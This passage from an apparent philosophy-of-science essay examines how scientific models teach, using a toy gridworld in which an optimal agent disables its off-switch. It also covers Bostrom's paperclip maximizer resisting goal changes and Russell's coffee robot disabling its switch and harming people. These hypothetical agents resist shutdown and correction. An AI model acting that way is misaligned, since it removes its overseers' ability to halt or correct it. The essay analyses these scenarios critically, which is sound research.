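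Changing the mode can change what people can find out. Volterra's equations describe whole populations, so nobody can use them to study encounters between individual animals. Michael Weisberg and a colleague rebuilt the model as a simulation of separate individuals, which lets people study such encounters but is harder to analyze. Notation can matter even when the content stays the same. Knuuttila cites experiments in which people found the same abstract structure easier to grasp in some forms than in others. She also cites the historian Ursula Klein, who called Berzelius's chemical formulas "paper tools" because chemists could try out ideas about a substance by rearranging letters and numbers on a page.

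Knuuttila distinguishes two senses of "representation" to explain why she talks so much about representational tools while doubting the value of representation. Internal representation is the content that signs convey to people who know how to read them. External representation is a relation between a model and a real target. A road sign for a dangerous bend means the same thing in a storeroom to anyone who knows the system of signs, but it represents a particular bend only when it stands beside a road. In the internal sense, a marked square in the button grid represents a stop mechanism whether or not any real machine has one. Knuuttila acknowledges that philosophers who write about fiction already draw a similar distinction. Frigg's two senses of "represent" are an example.

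### Tobin's passive money

Her two main cases are models whose makers were not trying to represent any actual system. The first comes from economics. In the 1950s and 1960s the monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, argued against the dominant Keynesian school that the supply of money drives incomes and prices. Their most important evidence was a finding by Friedman and his co-workers that the stock of money and its rate of growth both tended to turn up or down before incomes did, which suggested that money was the cause. Critics answered that one thing can come before another without causing it.

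In *Money and Income* (1969), James Tobin, an economist at Yale, accepted Friedman's observations but asked whether an economy in which money has no causal role could produce them. He built two artificial economies. In the one he called ultra-Keynesian, investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply passively adapts to the needs of trade. In the other, which follows Friedman, the monetary authorities set the money supply, and money drives income. He then compared when money and income would reach their turning points in each.

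Money can turn before income even when it only follows income, and a simpler case than Tobin's shows part of the reason. Suppose income rises and falls in a smooth four-year cycle, and the stock of money follows the same cycle six months late. In such a cycle, a quantity grows fastest a quarter of a cycle before it peaks, so money grows fastest one year before its stock peaks, which is six months before income peaks. Someone who compared the growth of money with the level of income would see money leading by half a year, even though it follows income. The stock of money still peaks after income here, so the example does not match everything that Friedman found.

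The ultra-Keynesian model does match it. At a conference in 1969, Tobin said its leads and lags coincided precisely with the summary that Friedman and Anna Schwartz had published. The economy in which money was the cause fitted their findings much less well. By Tobin's account, Friedman responded that he knew better than to think timing had anything to do with causation. Friedman also objected, Knuuttila recounts, that the model's equation for the demand for money was not genuinely Keynesian. His first reply concedes the point about timing, but his objection to the equation is irrelevant to it, because a single economy of any kind in which passive money moves first is enough to make the point.

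The model is hard to defend as a representation of anything. It fixes the price level and makes investment insensitive to interest rates, and its author warned readers not to take it for a real economy. Knuuttila therefore thinks its value lies in establishing a possibility. She distinguishes what is epistemically possible, meaning that present knowledge does not rule it out, from what is objectively possible, meaning that it could really exist or happen. The equations show that passive money is compatible with the timing evidence. The paper does not address whether such an economy could exist.

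There are some grounds for thinking so. Knuuttila points to a long line of economists, from Knut Wicksell in the nineteenth century to today's post-Keynesians, who have proposed theories in which the economy determines its own money supply. Tobin gave another reason in his conference remarks. The monetarists complained that the Federal Reserve had let the money supply grow and shrink with business activity. If they were right, he argued, money had been responding to the economy during the period their evidence covered.

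### A ring of three genes

In her second case, biologists went further and built the possible system. Many organisms keep time inside their cells, and since the 1960s researchers had explained this by feedback, in which the products of some genes control other genes. They had borrowed the idea from physics and engineering, and nobody had directly shown that such a circuit could work in a cell. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler published the repressilator, an artificial circuit they had built to test the idea.

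The repressilator is a ring of three genes, each of which makes a protein that represses the next gene. When the first protein is plentiful, it represses the second gene, so the second protein runs down. Nothing then represses the third gene, and its protein builds up until it shuts off the first gene. The first protein runs down, the second recovers and represses the third gene, and the first becomes plentiful again. A ring of two genes could settle with one protein high and the other low, but a ring of three can't settle this way because going once around it always reverses the starting state. All three proteins could still settle at a middling level, so whether the ring oscillates depends on how strongly the genes act.

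Elowitz and Leibler first described the ring with equations for the three proteins and the RNA messages from which cells make them. According to Knuuttila, their simulations showed that the oscillations were most likely to sustain themselves if the genes were highly active when switched on and the repression was tight. But most of the biochemical quantities were unknown, so Elowitz and Leibler couldn't tell from the equations whether the ring would work in a real cell.

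To find out, they put the three genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, in an arrangement that does not occur in nature, and added a fluorescent protein that made the oscillations visible under a microscope. The bacteria did oscillate, which Elowitz later called "both reassuring and somewhat surprising". The review *Biological Oscillators in Nanonetworks* gives an average period of 150 minutes in the simulations and 160 minutes, give or take 40, in the laboratory, where at least 40 percent of the cells oscillated. The rhythm was irregular and varied from cell to cell in timing and strength. When the researchers added chance events to their equations, the results indicated that random fluctuations caused this variability.

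This raised the question of how cells could ever keep regular time and synchronize with one another. Living cells are hard to adjust and to see into, so another group built the ring from resistors, capacitors and amplifiers, with three voltages in place of the three protein concentrations. The electronic version also has noise and delays, but it oscillated regularly, and the group got several such circuits to synchronize. The group couldn't explain why the bacteria had failed to synchronize, because they had no good way to relate the electrical quantities to the biochemical ones.

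Later work has improved both versions. *An Electronic Analog of Synthetic Genetic Networks* (Hellen, Volkov and colleagues, 2011) proposes a circuit that follows the chemistry of the genes more closely and is easy to adjust. Biologists have made the bacteria much less noisy by modifying the genes, although *Light-driven synchronization of optogenetic clocks* explains that the rhythm is now slower.

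In Knuuttila's terms, the living and electronic versions share a mode (the ring design) but differ in medium. Only the bacteria could show that the design works in a cell, and this is her best evidence that people can learn partly from the medium. The fiction account fits the equations well enough, since they prompt people to imagine a ring of genes. It fits the bacteria less well, because no rule about what to imagine determines what *E. coli* will do. None of the versions was meant to represent a natural circuit, and their success does not show that natural clocks work the same way.

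### Three problems of coordination

In *Imagination extended and embedded*, Knuuttila (2017) argues that Godfrey-Smith and Frigg are wrong to separate the imagined system from its description and give the imagined system priority. Scientists then have to coordinate the imagined system with real systems, with its description, and with what other scientists imagine.

Godfrey-Smith raised a difficulty about comparing real systems with properties that nothing real has. The artifact account postpones this comparison but does not avoid it, because anyone who draws a conclusion about real machines from a gridworld still has to say what the two have in common.

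Scientists can reach an imagined system only through some representation of it, and changing the representation often changes what they can learn. Knuuttila compares the predator-prey equations with a simulation of individual predators and prey. She argues that if both describe the same imagined system, the fiction account misses an important difference between them. Frigg can reply that they are different models by his condition, because claims about encounters between individuals are true only in the simulation. Her argument is stronger when two notations are equivalent. She cites the philosopher Marion Vorms, who argues that formulations of classical mechanics with the same content are still suited to different inferences. The imagined system can't explain this difference, since it is the same in each case.

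Weisberg worried that scientists imagine different things and so may not all be studying the same system. Frigg replied, in a passage that Knuuttila quotes, that if people respect the rules of the game, "everybody involved in the game has the same imaginings". Taken literally, this is false, because two people can follow the rules of the button grid while one pictures a robot on wheels and the other a blinking dot.

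In *The Fictional Character of Scientific Models* (2019), the philosopher of fiction Stacie Friend gives a better version of the reply. She relies on Walton's point that what is true in a game does not depend on what anyone imagines. One biologist may picture Volterra's predators as sharks and another as foxes, but neither detail is true in the model. So shared rules do fix shared content, even when people picture the model differently. The same point answers Knuuttila's complaint that nobody can follow a complex nonlinear system in their head. People can imagine that something is the case without having an image of it, and a computer can work out what else is true in the model.

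Knuuttila thinks the relevant rules govern how to use and interpret equations, diagrams and programs that everyone can see. If so, these tools keep scientists in agreement, and the imagined system adds nothing. This is plausible for arithmetic, but readers of the button grid also rely on the rule that the agent acts optimally, which is not a rule of notation. Knuuttila could count it among the norms for interpreting a model in its context, but those norms would then serve the same purpose as Frigg's principles of generation. She allows that the two accounts could complement each other if the fiction account put less emphasis on imagined objects.

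She also accepts fiction as one way of using a model. People use a model as a fiction when they study it for its own sake and set aside whether it is true of anything. When they use the same model to make a testable claim about a particular system, they are no longer using it as a fiction.

### A description together with its content

Salis (2019), in *The New Fiction View of Models*, combines the two approaches by defining a model M as a description D together with its content C, or M = [D, C]. Her main example is the equation for a simple pendulum:

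d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

A mathematician could study this line of symbols without thinking of a pendulum. It becomes a model description when people read θ as the angle of a swinging bob, L as the length of its string and g as the pull of gravity. They are then to imagine a bob with no size on a string with no mass. Using calculus, they can work out that, for small swings, the bob takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to go back and forth once, which is 2.007 seconds for a string of 1 meter when g is 9.8 meters per second squared. This figure is part of the content even though the description doesn't state it.

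Salis compares a model to a whole novel, text and story together, whereas Frigg compares the imagined system to a character or place in a novel. Frigg wants the imagined system to stand for a target, but something that does not exist can't stand for anything. Salis avoids this difficulty because her model consists of a description and the propositions it expresses, so it exists if propositions do. She holds that there is no imagined system besides the model. To explain why people still seem to be thinking about one, she describes a mayor who reads the plans for a new bridge. The mayor collects information in a mental file, just as she would for an existing bridge, although there is no bridge yet for the file to be about. Readers of a description of an unbuilt AI agent may be doing the same.

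Knuuttila notes that she and Salis both make the description part of the model, but they disagree about how much the description matters. Salis thinks people can describe one model in English or Chinese, much as they can formulate one theory in different sentences, and she leaves open exactly which changes would produce a new model. On the artifact account, how people build a model affects what they can do with it. A gridworld's code has the same content on paper as on a computer, but a researcher can train a learning algorithm only on the computer.

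### Abstract artifacts and models as tools

Other philosophers use the word "artifact" for something different. As Salis reports, Amie Thomasson and Martin Thomson-Jones hold that the systems modelers describe are abstract artifacts. They treat Volterra's predators as some philosophers treat Sherlock Holmes, as abstract objects that exist because someone created them. Thomasson accepts that an abstract object can't eat anything, except within the fiction. Friend argues that abstract objects therefore don't help explain how scientists learn. To find out how fast the predators consume the prey, scientists have to work out what the description prescribes, just as they would if the abstract objects did not exist.

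Knuuttila's artifacts are things that people can see and work on. She takes from Thomasson the idea that a fictional character depends on copies of texts and on people who can read them, but she gives the copies a much larger role. The contrast with Thomasson is limited, because Knuuttila says that a model is usually a kind of artifact, as the chair is a kind of furniture, and nobody can pick up a kind. But people learn from a kind of model by working on a particular copy.

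The phrase "models as tools" comes from Adrian Currie, not Gregory Currie, the critic of Frigg. According to Salis, Adrian Currie identifies a model with its description, which he also calls its vehicle. Knuuttila also calls models tools, but she does not equate a model with its description. On her account, marks on paper serve as a model only under an interpretation, which depends on the scientific context and on what people already know.

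### Changing the button grid

If people learn from models by manipulating them, they should be able to learn something by changing the numbers in the button grid. The original result, that an agent can disable its off-switch without wishing to survive, has the same form as Tobin's result that money can turn first without being a cause. Changing one number at a time shows what the grid result depends on.

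If a step costs c points instead of 1, the earlier condition for pressing the button, d < pG, becomes cd < pG.

| Change to the grid | Direct route | By way of the button | Optimal route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 36 | Button |
| Detour of 26 extra steps instead of 6 | 17 | 16 | Direct |
| Stop probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | −3 | 36 | Button |
| Step cost of 3 points instead of 1 | 1 | 8 | Button |
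| Step cost of 5 points instead of 1 | −15 | −20 | Direct |

Each extra step in the detour reduces the advantage of pressing the button by 1 point, but the agent presses it whenever the detour adds fewer than 25 steps. Pressing the button is better by 19 points with 6 extra steps and by only 1 point with 24, yet the agent does the same thing in both cases. Behavior in a single grid is therefore a poor guide to how strong the agent's incentive is.

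The stop probability has a more troubling effect. With the original detour, the agent gains by pressing the button to disable the off-switch whenever the switch works more than 12 percent of the time, and it gains more as the switch becomes more reliable. To remove this incentive by adjusting the stop probability alone, a designer would have to accept an off-switch that fails at least 88 percent of the time.

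Raising the penalty per step would discourage the detour, but it might not make the agent take the direct route. The direct route scores higher than the button route only when the penalty exceeds about 4.17 points, and by then both routes lose points overall. The direct route stops being worthwhile at 3.125 points per step and the button route at about 3.57. If the agent could stand still without penalty, raising the step penalty would take it from pressing the button to doing nothing, and it would not walk straight across at any penalty. The description of the grid leaves open whether standing still is penalized, which didn't matter when the penalty was 1 point per step. This is a small example of Knuuttila's observation that successful models generate new questions as well as answers.

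The result also depends on the simplification of deducting points for the whole route even when the agent is halted. Suppose instead that the agent loses points only for the steps it has taken, and that the stop square is the first one it enters. At 3 points per step, it loses 3 points if the mechanism halts it and 24 if it gets through, or 13.5 on average. The direct route is then worth 11.5 points against 8 for the button route, so the agent goes straight across. In general, if the stop square is at step k of a direct route of n steps, the agent presses the button when c(d + p(n − k)) < pG. The added term, p(n − k), is the expected number of steps that halting saves on the direct route.

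The shortcut does not affect the optimal route at 1 point per step, but it determines that route at 3 points. This is the difficulty Knuuttila described, in which a result depends on the whole model and the assumption responsible is hard to find. Training a hundred agents on the original grid would not have exposed the assumption either.

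## How findings about a model are carried over to the world

The button grid's totals and the rule that the agent presses the button whenever d < pG are both about an agent on a board. A researcher needs a further step to learn anything about a real AI system from them. Levy, in *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, calls this step exportation and suggests that it may be the most important issue of all, since people mostly build models to learn about something else. Philosophers have proposed several ways of taking this step, and they disagree about how much the model itself can help.

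### Comparing properties

The most familiar idea is that people learn about a target from a model that resembles it. People often compare imaginary things with real ones. Godfrey-Smith mentions the likeness between George Orwell's *Animal Farm* and events in Russia, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod's comparison of soldiers in the trenches of the First World War with players in a simulated game. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had objected that everything is similar to everything else in some way, which would make such comparisons empty, but context usually settles which similarities matter. Readers of *Animal Farm*, for example, could ignore the fact that its rulers are pigs and still compare its events with those in Russia.

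The kind of similarity also matters. Weisberg's account, which Levy considers the most developed, distinguishes similarity in a system's attributes from similarity in its underlying mechanism. A cleaning robot that rolled over its own off-switch by accident would behave like the button grid's agent, but it would share the agent's mechanism only if it had learned to do this because halts reduced its reward. Robert Sugden's credible worlds and Uskali Mäki's isolation of causes, both from the philosophy of economics, are further attempts to say which resemblances count.

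How can an agent that does not exist resemble anything? Frigg answers that people compare properties rather than objects. Godfrey-Smith objects that properties nothing has are about as puzzling as objects that do not exist, but he reports a defense by Amie Thomasson and allows that it may work. She argues that because we can truly say no real surface is frictionless, we can speak of the property of being frictionless, though the same reasoning does not give us frictionless objects. *Imagination and fiction in modelling* raises a different objection, that views based on Walton cannot make sense of comparisons between models and targets because they treat model descriptions as props for prescribed imagining. Frigg's principles of generation do fix only what is true in the model, so a comparison with the world has to draw on something else.

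The puzzle about properties is less serious for the button grid than it looks, because real devices can earn more when nobody can switch them off, just as a real courier can earn more with a permit. Perfectly optimal behavior in a complicated environment is more likely to be a property that nothing has. In practice, it is hard to say how close a real system must come to optimal behavior for the comparison to be useful.

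### Conditionals and approximation

Godfrey-Smith tries to deal with closeness directly. He holds that modeling yields conditionals of the form "if a system had features A, it would do C", which raises the question of why anyone should care about one whose if-clause nothing satisfies. His explanation has five steps:

1. If A, then C.
2. If approximately A, then approximately C.
3. Either approximately A is false, or approximately C is true.
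4. Approximately A is true.
5. Therefore, approximately C is true.

Modelers establish the conditional in step 1 by studying the model. Step 3 turns the conditional in step 2 into a claim about the actual world, and step 4 has to come from other information about the target. The risky move is from step 1 to step 2, which Godfrey-Smith admits is not logically valid. It fails for credit card numbers, because a number that is almost right will not pay even part of a bill. It works for a pendulum, because a real one that is close to the ideal one swings with an approximately constant frequency if its swings are small.

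In the button grid, whether approximately optimal agents behave like the optimal policy depends on the length of the detour. Suppose an agent is approximately optimal if it earns at least 90 percent of the highest possible expected total. With the original detour of 6 extra steps, the highest total is 36 points, so the agent must average at least 32.4. The direct route is worth 17 points. If the agent takes the button route with probability q and the direct route otherwise, then 36q + 17(1 − q) must be at least 32.4. That makes q at least 0.81, so an approximately optimal agent presses the button most of the time. If the detour adds 24 steps, however, the button route is worth only 18 points, and 90 percent of that is 16.2. An agent that always takes the direct route still averages 17, so it is approximately optimal even though it never presses the button and the optimal policy always does.

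Modelers can also become more confident in applying a finding to the world by checking whether different idealizations lead to the same result, which philosophers call robustness analysis. The original grid passes a few such checks. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the optimal policy presses the button whether or not a halted agent loses points for the whole route, and it also does so on DeepMind's board. But all these versions assume that the agent acts optimally, so their agreement is no evidence that real agents act optimally.

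Mathematical certainty in the model does not carry over to a conditional about the world. Godfrey-Smith points out that 7 + 5 = 12 is a necessary truth, but whether someone who adds five marbles to seven on a table will find twelve there depends on how marbles and tables behave. Similarly, the condition d < pG follows from the grid's numbers, but what a machine would do in a similar situation depends on facts about machines. Godfrey-Smith also leaves open whether such conditionals are true. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that almost all ordinary counterfactuals are false, because something improbable might always have happened instead. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conditional could still be a good guide to action even if it is false.

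Step 4 is missing for a machine that nobody has built, because there is nothing to inspect. A designer can still treat the conditional in step 2 as a warning about any machine that comes close to satisfying its if-clause. It remains unclear how close the machine must come, because Godfrey-Smith does not analyze what it means for a system to satisfy a description approximately.

### Make-believe about the target itself

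Another response is to do without the imagined system, which leaves nothing to compare with the target. Toon, in *Imagination in scientific modeling*, compares models with Robert Graves's historical novel *I, Claudius*. Its readers imagine things about the real emperor Augustus, some of them true, such as his victory over Mark Antony, and some probably invented, such as his wife Livia's manipulation of him. Similarly, physicists who treat the Sun and the Earth as perfect spheres imagine something false about the real Sun and Earth. In Levy's everyday example, someone who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the real town is by imagining Italy as a boot.

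On this direct view, people still have to decide which imagined claims to believe. Poznic (2016), in *Make-Believe and Model-Based Representation in Science*, discusses Toon's example of a weight bouncing on a spring. Physicists imagine that the weight is a single point, which is false. They also imagine that each bounce takes 2π√(m/k), which is roughly true (m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring). Both claims belong to the model, and Poznic finds nothing in Toon's account that a physicist could use to decide which of them to assert about the real spring.

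Levy answers with the idea of partial truth, which Godfrey-Smith describes. A statement about the number of planets is partly about planets and partly about numbers, and people who think numbers don't exist can still accept the part about planets. Modelers could likewise remove the idealizing part of a description and keep the rest. Godfrey-Smith prefers approximation because many claims based on old theories seem to him close to the truth, rather than exactly true of part of their subject.

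The board and the coin toss can be removed from the button grid, but it is harder to decide whether to remove the assumption that the agent acts optimally. The grid gives no result about what an agent does without this assumption, yet keeping it may make the result false of every real agent. Someone who already knew how real agents behave could decide, but they would not need the grid to find out.

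The direct view suits a toy environment whose target exists. Engineers who own a warehouse robot could imagine that robot on a small board with a button. Machines that nobody has built are still the hard case. Toon suggests that make-believe can cover models without targets too, and reports Levy's view that many such models either have a target after all or are just mathematics. Both options raise problems for the button grid. If the grid is just mathematics, it is the same problem as the courier's and is no longer about an off-switch. If it has an existing target, the best candidates are today's reinforcement learning agents. A conclusion about future machines would then need a further inference from those agents to later ones, which make-believe about today's agents does not supply.

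### Four conditions and a key

With the philosopher James Nguyen, Frigg has since developed an account on which a model need not resemble its target at all. They call it DEKI, after its four conditions of denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, defends a version of it. He defines a model as an object that people interpret and use to draw attention to certain properties, like the water in the Phillips–Newlyn machine, which they interpret as money. A model M represents a target T if and only if:

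1. M denotes T, as a name denotes its bearer.
2. M exemplifies properties P₁, …, Pₙ, which means that it has them and that people use it to refer to them.
3. A key associates P₁, …, Pₙ with properties Q₁, …, Qₙ.
4. People impute Q₁, …, Qₙ to T, which means that they attribute these properties to it.

A cloth sample in a curtain shop exemplifies only such things as its color and material, because customers use it to choose curtains. It may also have come from China by boat, but it doesn't exemplify that. Litmus paper shows why a key is useful, because its color is nothing like the acidity of a liquid and people need a rule to get from one to the other. On a map, the key includes the scale. If people want to attribute to the target exactly the property the model has, the key leaves that property unchanged.

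A model can meet the four conditions and still represent its target badly. For Sartori, M is an accurate representation of T with regard to Q₁, …, Qₙ if and only if M exemplifies P₁, …, Pₙ, a proper key converts these into Q₁, …, Qₙ, people impute Q₁, …, Qₙ to T, and T actually has them. He also distinguishes internal correctness, which means interpreting the model as its assumptions allow, from external correctness, which depends on what the target is like. For example, a treasure hunter can read every symbol on a map correctly and still find nothing buried at the X.

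Sartori's version is awkward for research on future AI. He argues that a relation can hold only between things that exist, so the plans for an unbuilt bridge do not represent it, though they may once it is built. By the same reasoning, a toy environment does not yet represent an unbuilt machine. One way around this is to let the environment denote a class, as general terms do. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are a class with members today. Some future machines may also belong to it, but they may not resemble today's members.

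Exemplification brings back the puzzle about properties, because a model must have the properties it exemplifies, and no agent in the button grid really presses anything. Sartori answers that the object behind a model of this kind can be either a fictional object or a mathematical structure. This leaves open which one it is, but people can still write down a key without deciding.

Poznic observes that mapmakers know the key to their map because they chose the projection and the symbols, whereas the key to a model is a hypothesis, as Frigg accepts. Any claim reached with that key is then a hypothesis too, so Poznic doubts that the account explains how models give us knowledge. Levy notes that a key can be almost any consistent mapping, so most of what matters depends on the particular key. Some philosophers may think this generality keeps the account from explaining much. Both are fair criticisms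 of the account as a theory of how models succeed, but neither is a reason to avoid using its conditions to find out exactly what someone is claiming.

### Two keys for the button grid

Two researchers can agree on every calculation in the button grid and still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose both take the goal to stand for completing a task, the stop mechanism for people's means of halting an AI system, the button for a way to disable those means, and the points for the reward that designers use in training. One researcher might use what we can call the behavior key to turn the optimal policy into a claim about what trained systems will do, while the other uses a scoring key to turn it into a claim about what earns the most reward.

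| In the button grid | Claim under the behavior key | Claim under the scoring key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The optimal policy presses the button | A trained system will disable its off-switch when it can | Disabling the off-switch earns more reward |
| It does so whenever d < pG | A trained system will disable the switch whenever the extra effort costs less than the switch would | The reward favors disabling the switch whenever the extra effort costs less than the switch would |
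| It gains more from the button as the stop mechanism becomes more reliable | A trained system will accept more effort to disable a more reliable switch | A more reliable switch makes disabling it more profitable |

The grid isn't enough to determine which key is right. Imagine two laboratories that train systems on real tasks with this structure. In the first, training always finds the policy with the most reward, and the systems disable their switches. In the second, the systems never discover how to disable their switches and go straight to the goal. The grid's description, rules and totals of 36 and 17 are the same for both laboratories, so nobody could tell from them which laboratory they were in. But the behavior key gives true claims only in the first. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because each researcher can apply their own key to the new results.

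The scoring key's claims are true in both laboratories only because the example assumes their tasks have the right structure. If designers also penalized a system for touching the switch, disabling it might no longer earn the most. So even the more modest claims depend on facts about real tasks that have to come from outside the grid.

Internal correctness rules out some keys, such as one that turned the goal's 50 points into a prediction about 50 companies, which nothing in the description would justify. It does not rule out the behavior key, because that key has a respectable precedent in physics. Poznic notes that Frigg's example of a key is the ideal limit, in which a real system comes closer and closer to an idealized one. A physicist can polish a surface and observe that objects on it behave increasingly as they would without friction. A researcher who uses the behavior key needs similar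 evidence that more training brings a system's policy closer to the optimal one. DeepMind's two algorithms learned different routes on the same board, which suggests that whether training does this depends on the algorithm.

Another possible key lies between these two. Sartori mentions Nguyen's proposal to translate what is true in a highly idealized model into a claim about what the target is susceptible to. The grid's result would then mean that training with this sort of reward can produce a system that disables its off-switch. One trained system that did so would be enough to support this claim, and it would not be refuted if another system left its switch alone. The claim is therefore much easier to defend than the behavior key's, but it leaves out how often the problem would arise, which a company would want to know before deploying a system.

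### Justification from inside and outside the model

If a model alone is not enough to justify its key, part of the justification has to come from elsewhere. Knuuttila says that the justification is distributed. Part of it is built into the model, because modelers use established theories, data and methods to construct it. The rest comes from comparing the model's results with other models, experiments, observations and background theories, which she calls triangulation. She expects triangulation to involve many people and usually to be inconclusive.

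The button grid has some justification built in. The theory of Markov decision processes guarantees that there is an optimal policy, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The grid also rewards the agent for reaching the goal, much as designers of real systems often reward an agent for completing a task. These points support the scoring key much better than the behavior key. The 50 points and the stop probability of 0.5 are not based on any study of real machines.

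Features built into a model can also mislead people about how common those features are in the world. The grid had a button because the experiment required one, and the designer put it close enough to the route to be worth a detour. The result shows that such a situation is possible, but it is not evidence about how many real tasks offer an easy way to disable a switch. Building twenty grids, each with a button near the route, would not provide that evidence either.

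Researchers would have to fill these gaps by triangulation. To support the behavior key, they could train agents in environments not designed around a button and study whether learning algorithms tend to find the policies with the highest reward. Evidence is most useful here when it does not depend on the grid's own assumptions. D'Ancona's market figures were good evidence for Volterra because they did not depend on his equations. Similarly, the biologists who built the repressilator learned things from living cells that their equations could not show.

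Sartori says much the same about external correctness. When scientists can't examine the target directly, they have to check whether the model follows from well-confirmed theories and whether its results agree with those of other models and the rest of what they know. He and Knuuttila divide the subject differently, but both would have a researcher look for the same evidence.

### Is representation needed at all?

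Despite this agreement, Knuuttila wants to explain how we learn from models without starting from representation. Sartori answers five challenges from artifactualists, the philosophers who, like Knuuttila, think of models primarily as artifacts.

The simplest challenge is that many successful models do not represent anything, which Sartori accepts. Plans for an unbuilt bridge don't, and neither do very simple models that scientists use only as a first step towards better ones. Biologists sometimes use one organism to develop techniques for use on another, which does not require them to attribute any property to the second. But Sartori argues that people have been too quick to exclude some cases. For example, scientists use the water flea *Daphnia* to detect pollution. A key connects the flea's state with the level of toxicity, so the flea meets the four conditions even though it does not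 look like polluted water.

Sartori also reinterprets Tobin's model of an economy in which money is passive, which Knuuttila values for establishing a possibility. He grants that Tobin was not describing how any real economy works, but he thinks the result can also be a claim that real economies could work this way under certain conditions. Tobin's model then has the same target as Friedman's, which would explain how the two models can compete.

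A deeper challenge, which Sartori finds in the work of both Knuuttila and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira, who calls the representational view of models a dead end, is that representation does not explain anything. If a model can represent its target and still be wrong about it, then representing the target can't be what makes it successful. Sartori agrees that representing a target doesn't guarantee success, but replies that representing it accurately is a different matter. People can decide to treat a pencil as a model of the universe, but they can't make it accurate by deciding that it is. The four conditions also give people a way to find out where a model went wrong. Sartori complains in turn that the artifactualists' account of models, as objects people build to answer scientific questions, is much too general.

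This reply succeeds only in part. Saying that a model taught us something because its target really has the properties we attributed to it nearly repeats the claim that it taught us something. Sartori accepts that the reasons for believing these attributions lie partly outside the model, which is Knuuttila's main point. His four conditions add a way to diagnose failures. If a prediction based on the button grid turned out to be false, we could ask whether the arithmetic was wrong, the key was wrong, or the prediction was about a system outside the class that the grid denotes. His complaint is fair to the slogan but less fair to Knuuttila's case studies, which describe in detail how particular constraints and materials made an answer possible.

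Sartori regards the remaining challenges as matters of emphasis. Artifactualists want philosophers to study modeling as an activity, and he agrees that interpretations and keys change with experience. A trained reader, for example, sees a likely tumor in a brain scan where a beginner sees shades of gray. Artifactualists also stress that models are partly independent of both theory and data, and Sartori replies that modelers are free to add assumptions that come from neither. To the complaint that philosophers have neglected the materials models are built from, he replies that Frigg and Nguyen first developed DEKI for physical models, and he leaves the details of each material to case studies.

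### Verbal and substantive differences

Some of this dispute is about words. Knuuttila says that a model without a target can still represent things internally, as a road sign in a storeroom does. Sartori calls such a model a Z-representation, where Z is the subject people interpret it as being about, so an off-switch grid with no real machine as its target is an off-switch representation. Both mean that a model can have content without standing for anything real. Godfrey-Smith holds that model systems do not come with an interpretation that connects them to the world, but he suspects this may partly be about whether the word "model" includes the interpretation. Researchers need the same evidence whether they use "model" for the grid alone or for the grid and the scoring key together.

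Knuuttila's attention to the medium helps to separate two claims that look alike under the four conditions but support different inferences. "The agent presses the button" can be a result that someone calculated on paper or an observation of a learning algorithm on a computer. Only the observation is evidence about a real algorithm. Sartori could record this distinction in his list of exemplified properties, but he could easily apply the conditions without doing so. Knuuttila, however, does not require modelers to write down a key, and they can build and adjust gridworlds with great skill without ever saying what the results are supposed to show about other systems.

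The two readings of Tobin also lead to different conclusions. One is that an economy with passive money is possible, and the other is that the American economy could work that way, which depends on facts about American banks. For the button grid, the two claims are that an agent could disable its off-switch without wanting to survive, and that a particular company's system could do so. The calculation largely establishes the first claim, and an engineer could complete the case by building such an agent. To support the second, someone would have to examine the company's system and find out what its training rewarded, whether it can reach its off-switch, and whether it can work out how to disable it.

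## Imagined agents in thought experiments

Many people first encounter the button grid's conclusion in a story with no board or numbers. Two imagined agents are especially well known in AI safety: a machine that makes paperclips and a robot that fetches coffee. Both exist only in words, and readers easily assume things about them that the descriptions don't imply.

### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses paperclips to argue that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its sole goal could be to serve humanity, with no desire to rebel. The goal could also be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine would then resist any attempt to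 change that goal. Bostrom makes this claim about what is possible in a passage that warns against anthropomorphism, which he calls "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

Later in the paper, he returns to the example to describe a risk. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He wants to convince readers that the choice of a top goal matters enormously, because a superintelligence might be able to thwart anyone who tried to stop it. He doesn't say what the programmers' mistake was.

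Bostrom also explains why a machine would keep its goal, using a friendly machine as his example. If an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, then the change would be irrational. A friendly machine would therefore stay friendly, and by the same reasoning a paperclip maximizer would keep making paperclips. This reasoning applies only if the machine has an explicit goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Bostrom says it need not apply to people, because they may have no top goal. It need not apply to today's language models either, since developers train them and do not write a top goal into their code.

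### The coffee robot

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. He says it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to give the robot a survival instinct for this to happen, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell wanted this duller and more worrying picture to replace the Hollywood one, in which a machine becomes conscious and evil.

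In his lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell writes out the reasoning of a robot that must fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch. It adds that it must also Taser all the other customers at Starbucks.

The conclusion about the switch doesn't follow from those two premises alone. Someone who must catch a train, and can't catch it if dead, does not conclude that they must remove every hazard on the way to the station. The robot's reasoning also needs the following:

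- The robot chooses whichever action gives it the best chance of fetching the coffee, and nothing else counts.
- Someone might switch it off before it has the coffee.
- It knows about the switch and has a way to disable it.
- Disabling the switch does not reduce its chance of success in some other way.

Decision theory supplies the rule of choosing the best action, and Russell's word "sole" means that nothing else counts. He leaves readers to assume the rest, which are facts about the situation.

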